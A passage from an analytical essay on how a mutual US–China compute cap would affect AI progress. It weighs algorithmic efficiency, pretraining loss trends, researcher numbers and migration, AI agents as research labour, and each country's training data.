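That is a thought experiment, and the same paper offers a more hopeful explanation, or a more worrying one for anyone who wants the cap to hold. Developers may have built methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a cap, they would look for methods that work at a fixed scale, but nobody knows how many of those exist.

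Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many methods depend on scale but thinks this has little effect on measured progress. AI companies probably compare each new method with what they used a few months earlier. Compute grows only modestly in that time, so little of the measured gain can come from scale. Scale could account for much more of the gain in a comparison between 2012 and 2023, when compute increased enormously. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

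Magic, a US start-up with far fewer chips than the leading developers, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, according to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run cost about $500,000 and used somewhat over 10²³ FLOP, about half as much compute as GPT-3. That is well below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft treaty, which DeepSeek's run would have exceeded several times over. Magic attributes the result to tens of changes in design, training method and data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one or two big inventions matter. But Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

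### What OpenAI's loss data adds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that do not rely on benchmarks (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). They give the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better.

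Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss falls when a company trains bigger models as well as when its methods improve, so the figures don't show that algorithmic progress is now seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of saved-up research and used chips that it already had. The older figures fit that story. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although almost three years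 separate them. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI was catching up as that the quality of its research suddenly jumped.

Pretraining loss also fails to capture large differences in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A limit on pretraining alone would give companies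 a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to look for better training methods. Negotiators would have to count the compute for every stage of training, as the MIRI draft does.

### Would a cap slow the research itself?

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Barnett (2025) of MIRI. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's open model Llama 3, including those carried over from their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute for every model the researchers trained, including trials in which they removed one component to see what it contributed. He also worked out the combined peak speed of the chips they used. Where a paper gave too little detail, he sometimes asked the researchers, but some gaps remain.

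The sums are often tiny. The table converts his hardware figures into H100s.

| Innovation | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
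| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needs of training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces slow memory transfers | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, but needed many chips for a short time.

Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s. These caps are extremely strict, but he thinks the method overstates their effect, because researchers could have used their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in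 rival countries.

The compute needed for algorithmic innovations is growing, however. The FLOP per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, excluding projects that used negligible compute. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level might constrain this research, though developers used 10 to 100 times as much compute for their largest models in 2025.

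Barnett acknowledges several gaps in the count. Papers describe experiments that worked, and failed ones can use far more compute. Most papers also omit the later, larger tests that convince a company to rely on a method. The count excludes closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scale, and all innovations in post-training. If failures and later tests raise the compute required tenfold, the 2028 figures apply about two and a half years earlier, which is roughly now.

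Counting innovations also treats them as equally important. The transformer mattered more than most of the others combined, and its inventors needed only eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. So a cap would not have prevented the discovery. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and under a tight cap nobody would have seen how large that advantage becomes.

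Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 a team at OpenAI studied how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. It recommended too little text, partly because its test models were small. DeepMind corrected the recommendation in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 levels of compute. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

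Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that with the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. His estimate assumes that research output rises roughly with the square root of compute, and the square root of 5 is about 2.2. If AI systems did all the research, he expects the same cut in compute would slow progress about 3.5-fold, because there would also be fewer AI researchers.

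In Whitfill and Wu's formula, σ measures how easily researchers can replace compute. The square root is the case where σ = 1, but their data supported values of both 2.58 and roughly zero. The table uses their formula to show how much research output remains when experiment compute falls and the number of researchers stays the same. It again assumes that compute and researchers are equally important at the start.

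| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with a fifth of the compute | Output with a seventh of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 0.61 | 37% | 28% |
| Close to 0 | 20% | 14% |

Greenblatt's estimate of "about half" seems fairly accurate unless σ is close to zero. Progress at half the pace would still be fast. If efficiency would otherwise grow tenfold a year, it would instead grow by the square root of 10, or about 3.2-fold.

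Barnett and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Barnett asked whether a project could fit under a cap, and many could. Greenblatt estimated how much a whole field gets done in a year, which depends heavily on how many experiments researchers can run at once. A cap on total or research compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress considerably without coming close to stopping it. A cap on the size of single runs would slow it less, because it would not limit the number of small experiments.

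The right-hand column matters most for the contest between the two countries. If the US chip lead were frozen at 7 to 1 and both countries had equally good researchers, China would produce perhaps 30% to 50% as much research as the United States, and much less if σ is near zero. The chip lead would then keep giving the United States a lead in algorithms, and China would have to rely on methods that leak across the border.

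### What China has done with fewer chips

Since October 2022 the US chip controls have worked like a leaky cap on one side only, yet China's developers have stayed close.

DeepSeek's main contributions save compute and memory. It divided the "experts", the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model, into many smaller ones and found ways to spread work evenly among them. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training took about an eighteenth of the compute that a conventional model of that size would need. DeepSeek also invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory, making long conversations cheaper to serve.

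DeepSeek built mostly on other people's work. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, five were DeepSeek's own. He suspects even that count overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite themselves.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is known for its work on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, developed Muon largely through public contests to train a small model as fast as possible. Moonshot showed how to use it on large models and added a step to keep training stable for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Moonshot got the idea from the United States for free, and had enough chips to test it at scale and make it useful.

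On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open model trailed them by six. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and the AI Futures Project put China four to eight months behind the United States. Three months probably understates China's lag, because American companies hold back stronger models. OpenAI's loss record, for example, includes an internal model clearly ahead of anything it has released.

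### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese models trail American ones by only a short time despite a large deficit in chips, which suggests that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. The formula for effective compute gives a rough estimate of how much more. Suppose that the compute behind the largest American models grows fivefold a year, that efficiency grows threefold a year, and that China's largest runs use a seventh of the compute. American effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so a three-month gap amounts to a factor of 15^0.25, or about 2. To trail by only three months, China would need methods about 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 times as efficient. The table gives more exact results for other gaps and growth rates.

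| Gap between the countries | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 months | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Figures above 1 mean Chinese developers are more efficient, and figures below 1 mean American developers are. If the gap is six months or more and progress is fast, the supposed Chinese advantage disappears. The calculation also counts distillation as efficiency. The ratio for the largest runs may be well below 7 to 1, since a country with fewer chips can put a larger share of them into one run.

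Magic's tests allow a more direct comparison because they use the same held-out texts for several open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model, was about as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro on code, 1.3 times as efficient on research papers and more than eight times as efficient on mathematics. Kimi K2 was more efficient than Nemotron on code but less efficient on research papers and mathematics. Magic estimates from published figures that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Outsiders can't test the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but among the models they can check, there is little sign of a general Chinese advantage per FLOP.

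It is still reasonable to think that scarcity leads to efficiency, because each saved chip-hour is worth more. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips because of export rules, and its engineers put great effort into reducing the traffic over those links. Barnett also expects that strict caps would shift research towards methods that need less compute to develop. But Magic, an American company, responded in the same way to having few chips. Scarcity seems to have this effect in either country, so a cap that binds both would probably push American developers to use compute more efficiently too. China would then lose whatever advantage it now has from being the only one under pressure.

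Sceptics reply that Chinese developers had more chips than this account assumes. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, on 2,048 H800s, and the company said in its own report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. National totals are also easy to undercount. By ChinaTalk's middle estimates, legal purchases and Chinese-made chips come to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled and rented chips add another 1.5 million. Leaving out the smuggled and rented chips would make Chinese developers look about twice as efficient as they are.

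The sceptics are right to doubt the more dramatic claims, but they haven't shown that Chinese methods are poor. Even on the full count, the United States has more than five times as much compute as China, and a gap of some months is short given that difference.

### Reading the export controls as a test of a cap

China's record under the export controls since 2022 probably makes a strict cap look easier to live with than it would be. The controls took hold slowly. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began, and H800s remained legal until October 2023. So for the first year or more, Chinese developers worked largely with chips that the controls did not yet restrict. Smuggling and renting chips abroad later softened the effect. A mutual cap with inspections would close off much of this supply.

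Chinese developers have also been able to learn from American models built without a compute limit. Epoch AI thinks distillation helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, though it doesn't fully explain how DeepSeek caught up. If a cap also held back American models, Chinese developers would have less to copy. That would slow China's progress but not necessarily widen the gap, because American progress would slow too.

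A better test may start soon. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. That month, unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

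Greenblatt's estimate implies that a company whose compute is cut four- to fivefold would progress at half the speed. A cut that large would be plausible for a company that relies heavily on rented chips, although some of the delay would come from training the final model on fewer chips rather than from slower research. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the company still needs Nvidia's hardware despite its good methods. Barnett's prediction that export controls will hardly slow a rival's algorithms could still be right, since a company can keep finding better methods while its big models come out late. One test in 2027 will be whether Moonshot's next models are only late, or also less efficient than American models of the same date.

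## Compare researchers by who they are, where they work and what they can run

Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. A count of researchers by origin would list him as Chinese throughout, while a count by workplace would have listed him as American during his doctorate and Chinese now.

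Comparisons of the two countries often confuse the number of researchers from each country with the number working there, or use the number of graduates in place of either. Under a cap, where researchers work matters most at first, because it determines whose chips they can use. Where they come from gives some idea of who might move later, and the number of graduates gives some idea of how many new researchers each country could train.

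### Graduates, origin and workplace

*The Weakest Link*, a 2025 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), projects 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in China for 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States. It also counts 7 million software engineers in China and 4 million in the United States in 2023. Most of these people don't work on AI, and many of the American doctorates go to foreign students, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people in each country can improve a leading model.

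The usual source on elite researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. Its analysts sampled papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions, and recorded where each author worked and where each had studied as an undergraduate, a rough sign of origin. In 2019, 29% of the authors came from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025).

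In the next sample, from 2022, China's share by origin had risen to 47% and the American share had fallen to 18%, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. By workplace, the United States still led China 42% to 28%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, down from more than 5 to 1 three years earlier.

Four years is a long time in AI, and the best newer comparison counts papers, not people. Stanford HAI looked at the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the Chinese number rose from 33 to 41. (A paper with authors in several countries counts for each.)

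| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering doctorates, 2025 (projected) | about 40,000 | 77,000 |
| Top AI researchers by origin, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Top AI researchers by workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Contributions to the 100 most cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Counts of conference papers and citations miss unpublished work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their best methods secret, while DeepSeek and Moonshot describe theirs in detail, so these counts probably understate the American position at the frontier.

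Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* is much more favorable to the United States, which it calls home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far". In the underlying data, the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, and India, in second place, had 50,460. But Zeki, the company that collected the data, only identifies talent outside China, so the data show a large American lead over India and Germany and can't be used to compare the United States with China.

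If σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute, is 1 and both inputs are equally important, research output rises with the square root of each. A 1.5 to 1 lead in researchers then gives 22% more output, and a 7 to 1 lead in compute gives 2.6 times as much. China would need seven times as many researchers as the US, of the same quality, to make up for a frozen 7 to 1 deficit in chips. None of the measures in the table comes close to that. If compute were equal, though, a 22% difference in output could decide who leads.

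### Researchers who could change sides

Many of the top researchers counted under the US by workplace come from China. The Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* reports that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2022. Those institutions had 42% of the whole sample, so the two groups accounted for more than 31 percentage points of it. Americans made up only 18% of the sample, wherever they worked, so at least 13 points, or nearly a third of the US total, must have been researchers from China.

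When a Chinese-origin researcher moves from the US to China, the US loses one researcher and China gains one, so the gap between them changes by two. If 7% of all the researchers counted made that move, the US share would fall from 42% to 35% and China's would rise from 28% to 35%. That would take at most about half of the Chinese-origin researchers in the US. If all of them moved, China would lead by at least 41% to 29%.

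Few have returned to China so far. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still there, 10 were at Chinese institutions and 3 were elsewhere. At that pace, half would return in about 30 years.

A head count doesn't show that the ten who did go home were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of them was Yang Zhilin, so a loss of 1% of the group gave China one of its strongest AI developers.

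The sample is also small, so the true share of stayers could be anywhere from about 79% to 92% from sampling error alone. Researchers are classified by the location of their employer's headquarters, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing can count as having stayed in America. (Counting chips by owner has the same problem.) Everyone in the group had already reached a US institution by 2019, so the sample can't show how many younger researchers never came.

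DeepSeek's staff give some idea of that missing group. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution examined 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers. It found career records for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The first version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), covered 223 authors and found a share of 55.2%, so adding many new authors has barely changed the result. Among 31 people who appear on all seven papers, ten had purely Chinese careers.

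Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because the two studies sampled different groups. Carnegie picked people who were at US institutions and found that most had stayed. Hoover picked people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom would be expected to live in China. Neither figure is the chance that a typical Chinese researcher in the United States returns to China.

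Hoover also reports that the 80 authors with some American experience average 4,108 citations, while the median for all the authors is 681. A few heavily cited papers can raise an average, so typical members of the two groups probably differ by less than these figures imply. Still, the gap suggests that American training remains valuable to DeepSeek, even though the company can recruit most of its staff without it.

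The larger worry for the United States is attracting new researchers. Stanford HAI reports that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors, as a twelve-month rolling average, fell 92%, from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, though more still arrive than leave. The data come from Zeki, which doesn't track talent in China, so they may miss many moves between the two countries. But they fit Sheehan and Zhuang's impression that more of China's best students now stay at home.

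### Visas, recruitment and exit controls

Since 2018, American policy has made it harder for Chinese students and researchers to come to the US and stay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas, talk of banning Chinese students altogether and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

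The main route from an American degree to an American job is a work permit for recent graduates, followed by an H-1B visa for skilled workers, a limited number of which are issued each year. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions, initially for one year. It applied to people hired from abroad, while graduates already in the country could generally switch from a student visa without paying it. A leading AI company can afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants, since ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. So the fee mostly affects people early in their careers, before anyone knows which of them will be exceptional.

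China recruits more directly. ARI describes state programmes, successors to the Thousand Talents Program, that target hundreds of specific researchers a year, offering housing and signing bonuses above $400,000. The best private American offers are far higher, but Chinese companies can now also offer work on leading models, which hardly any could ten years ago.

Since the start of 2026, China has also limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began requiring the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get permission for even a short trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Officials had become more worried after Meta bought Manus, a company of Chinese origin, for $2 billion, a deal that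 Beijing later ordered undone. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) reports that new exit rules also let officials stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving.

These controls will probably keep some well-known people in China, but they could lead others to leave or stay abroad. Bloomberg expects that ambitious researchers may leave before they are important enough to need permission. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco might also hesitate to take a job in Hangzhou if it meant asking the government before visiting friends in California.

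### How a cap could change where researchers go

Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers choose American companies for higher pay, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. A cap would directly affect access to compute.

The United States has 7 times as much compute as China and had 1.5 times as many top researchers in 2022, so each top researcher there has about 4.7 times as much compute as one in China. If China now has as many top researchers as the United States, the ratio is closer to 7 to 1. A freeze at the present compute ratio would preserve this attraction for researchers. So would a rule that both countries use the same small percentage of their chips for research, although researchers in both would have less compute.

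An equal ceiling would eventually remove the US lead in compute per researcher. If both countries had the same compute and their 2022 numbers of researchers, a researcher in China would have 1.5 times as much compute as one in the United States. This would take a while, because China would first have to build or buy the chips. By ChinaTalk's count of Chinese compute, the United States has a little over 5 times as much compute as China. A ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents would immediately lower that to 1.8 times, and the two countries would then move towards equal compute as China added chips.

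A limit on the size of training runs would remove the attraction of working in the United States only for researchers who want to train the largest permitted model. Those who want to run many experiments would still be better off there.

Pay is harder to predict. Companies short of chips might not bid more for researchers, because in Whitfill and Wu's formula researchers become less productive when they have less compute for experiments. After a tenfold cut in experiment compute, one more researcher adds only 74% as much to output as before if σ is 2.58, and 32% as much if σ is 1. Salaries would rise only if companies valued each advance a good deal more than they do now. They might, since better methods would be one of the few remaining ways to get ahead. American companies have more revenue to spend on salaries, so a bidding war would draw researchers to the United States even if compute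 were equal.

On balance, Beijing's exit controls help China under either kind of cap, provided they don't deter too many researchers who would otherwise return. Under an equal ceiling, some Chinese researchers in the United States would have a good reason to go home, and Washington has no comparable system for keeping them. Under a freeze, researchers in China would still want to leave for better-equipped laboratories, but Beijing could stop many of the senior ones.

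These flows would take years to change the totals because families, mortgages and green cards keep people where they are. Few of the Carnegie group moved during six years of worsening relations. A cap would influence new graduates sooner, but if AI advances quickly, the contest might be over before those graduates make much difference.

### AI systems as research labour

Most caps would not limit how many researchers a company can hire, so researchers count as a free input. This is becoming less accurate because AI systems now do part of the research, and they run on the chips that a cap would limit.

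OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its research staff use coding agents, AI systems that write code and run experiments by themselves. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than the staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median staff member was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

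In a November follow-up under the same title, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000. In October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that required writing code to serve models.

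Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

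Less than a doubling may seem small beside 3.1 agent-days per human day, though the figures come from different companies. One possible reason is that an agent's day is worth much less than a person's. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Another possible reason is a shortage of compute for experiments. If σ is 1, quadrupling labour while keeping experiment compute fixed only doubles research output, even if every agent is as good as a person.

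Agents also need a lot of hardware. A typical OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's prices, which would pay for 50 H100s running around the clock if each costs $2 an hour. The real number of H100s is lower because those prices cover more than chips. The MIRI draft treaty would allow at most 16 H100s outside registered facilities, perhaps enough for a third of that researcher's agents.

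The table uses a simple calculation to show how this affects a comparison of researchers. It adds up human and AI research labour in each country under two caps. The calculation assumes that agents and people do interchangeable work, that both countries have equally good agents, and that both devote the same share of their chips to running agents. In the freeze, the countries have equally many human researchers. Under the equal ceiling, we assume China has 1.5 times as many, to see how much such an advantage would matter.

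| AI labour per human researcher in the United States | US lead in total labour, compute frozen at 7 to 1 | China's lead in total labour, equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 days per human day (3.1 agent-days, each worth a fifth of a person's) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.1 days | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 31 days | 5.9 | 1.0 |

As AI agents do more of the research, the ratio of US to Chinese research labour approaches the ratio of the two countries' compute. A freeze would therefore give the United States a large lead in labour without hiring anyone, while under an equal ceiling China's extra researchers would gradually stop mattering. In both cases, talent would matter less as an independent factor and compute would matter more, which counts against the claim that a cap makes the compute ratio secondary. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of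 Anthropic's scenarios for the end point of this trend, in which AI systems improve themselves and only compute limits the pace.

The assumption that agents and people are interchangeable is probably wrong in an important way. If people remain better at choosing which ideas to pursue, each good researcher could direct hundreds of agents, and a few exceptional people would become more valuable. Ten returnees like Yang Zhilin would then matter more than tens of thousands of extra doctorates, and the best measure of a country's talent would be how many such people it has and how much compute they can use.

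A cap on total chips limits AI labour, because every agent uses chips that could otherwise go to training, experiments or customers. But if the cap applies only to the size of training runs, the country with more chips could still use its spare ones to run AI agents as researchers.

OpenAI saw a small-scale example of this in August, when it restricted work on its new model Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The company concluded that researchers will find other uses for chips freed by a restriction. A limit on large training runs would probably have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

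A cap on the share of compute spent on research would have to specify whether running AI agents counts as research. The AI Futures Project would leave 5% of chips for improving models. If a company's own agents counted towards that 5%, they would compete with experiments for a very small budget. But two companies could sell agents to each other's researchers and report the use as service to outside customers. Unless the rules also covered what customers do with the agents, most of the 70% of chips reserved for customers could be used to run agents that do research, and the United States would have about seven times as much of this research labour to sell as China.

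## Compare data by what each country can actually train on

China has more than a billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States, and over 700 million surveillance cameras. ARI cites both figures as reasons to expect China to have a data advantage. But under a compute cap, data helps only if a model can learn something useful from it and there is enough permitted compute to process it. Most data from cameras and phones fails at least one of these tests.

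### How each kind of data depends on compute

Training on more text takes more compute, but Patel and Han showed in experiments that choosing better text saves compute. Other kinds of data also save compute in one way and use it in another.

| Kind of data | How it can save compute | How it uses compute |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, such as web pages and open code | Better selection teaches more per FLOP | Every extra token lengthens the training run |
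| Licensed and proprietary records | Small amounts can teach skills that public text covers badly | Little, because the amounts are small |
| User interactions | They show developers which faults to work on | Serving the users takes chips |
| Expert-made tasks and practice environments | Well-designed tasks teach more per attempt | The model makes many attempts at each task |
| Industrial and robot data | Recordings of real machines replace some simulation | Video and sensor readings are bulky to train on |
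| Model-generated data | A strong model's answers can quickly improve a weaker one | Somebody has to train and run the strong model |

A strict compute cap makes a large volume of data almost worthless. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model with 100 billion parameters on only about 1.7 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained even a very small Qwen3 model on 36 trillion, according to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). So a large developer already has about 20 times as much text as it could use in such a run. A billion people each writing 100 words a day would produce another 1.7 trillion tokens in about two weeks, but the developer would have no compute left to train on them.

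Under a looser cap, the volume of data might matter. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could train a trillion-parameter model on about 170 trillion tokens, nearly five times what Alibaba used. Developers would then have a reason to look for new sources of text, and a large population would be a bigger advantage.

A practice task for reinforcement learning might ask the model to fix a fault in a copy of a real software project, with an automatic check on the result. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what one task costs in compute:

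64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400 in total. Mechanize concludes that data and compute are complements and that developers should pay for good tasks. It sells such tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a cap would strengthen the argument. In the earlier example, a cap raises the virtual price of a chip-hour from $2 to $5 for one company, which makes the compute for each task worth $6,000 to that company. It will use fewer tasks and should pay more for the good ones, which favours the country with the best task designers over the one with the most people.

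### Does China's population give it more useful data?

The case for a Chinese advantage rests on access to data as well as the number of users. ARI argues that Chinese companies can collect data from American websites more easily than Americans can from Chinese ones, many of which block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number. The Chinese government has also given domestic organisations access to sensitive records, including a national database of genetic and medical data.

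Those medical records could be valuable for specialised biology models. Street footage is much less useful for a language model because it contains hardly any worked proofs or debugged programs. A government can therefore have a lot of data about its citizens but little that would make a model better at research.

American platforms also collect data from far more than 316 million people. Google, YouTube, X and Facebook have users in nearly every country, so their data covers many more languages. ARI thinks TikTok's reach is probably narrower than theirs combined. ARI also thinks American companies have the advantage in international business records, such as private code and financial transactions, because the United States has better-developed data agreements with its allies. However, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates ByteDance's video and Xiaomi's data on how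 people use their devices as at least as good as what Google and Apple have, though no public test shows which is better for training.

Data from user interactions may favour China less than the popularity of its models suggests. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements and then to more use. Developers have published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send its conversations to Alibaba. Alibaba can learn from the published variants, but so can its American rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models themselves, so they can see far more of what users ask and where the answers fail, within the limits of their privacy terms.

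China's strongest case for a data advantage is probably in data about the physical world. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. The United States still leads in self-driving cars, with Waymo and Tesla. Robot data could matter a lot for factories and armies, but it does little to improve the AI systems that write code and run experiments.

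Chinese developers depend partly on American suppliers for practice tasks. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Data labelling covers more than practice environments, and the figure could be quite inaccurate because it comes from two entrepreneurs in the business, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. For comparison, Anthropic alone had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter.

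It's not clear how much China would lose if these sales stopped. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that Washington could stop them under existing law. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls China's own industry for expert data relatively underdeveloped. But Interconnected describes data work as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and expects Chinese suppliers to meet the demand. Some Chinese developers already make their own data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI visited several Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and, according to bayesiansapien's summary *Lambert* (2026), noticed a preference for building such data over buying it. A sales ban would probably hurt China for a year or two, though specialists in some fields might be hard to replace.

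### Copyright and state control

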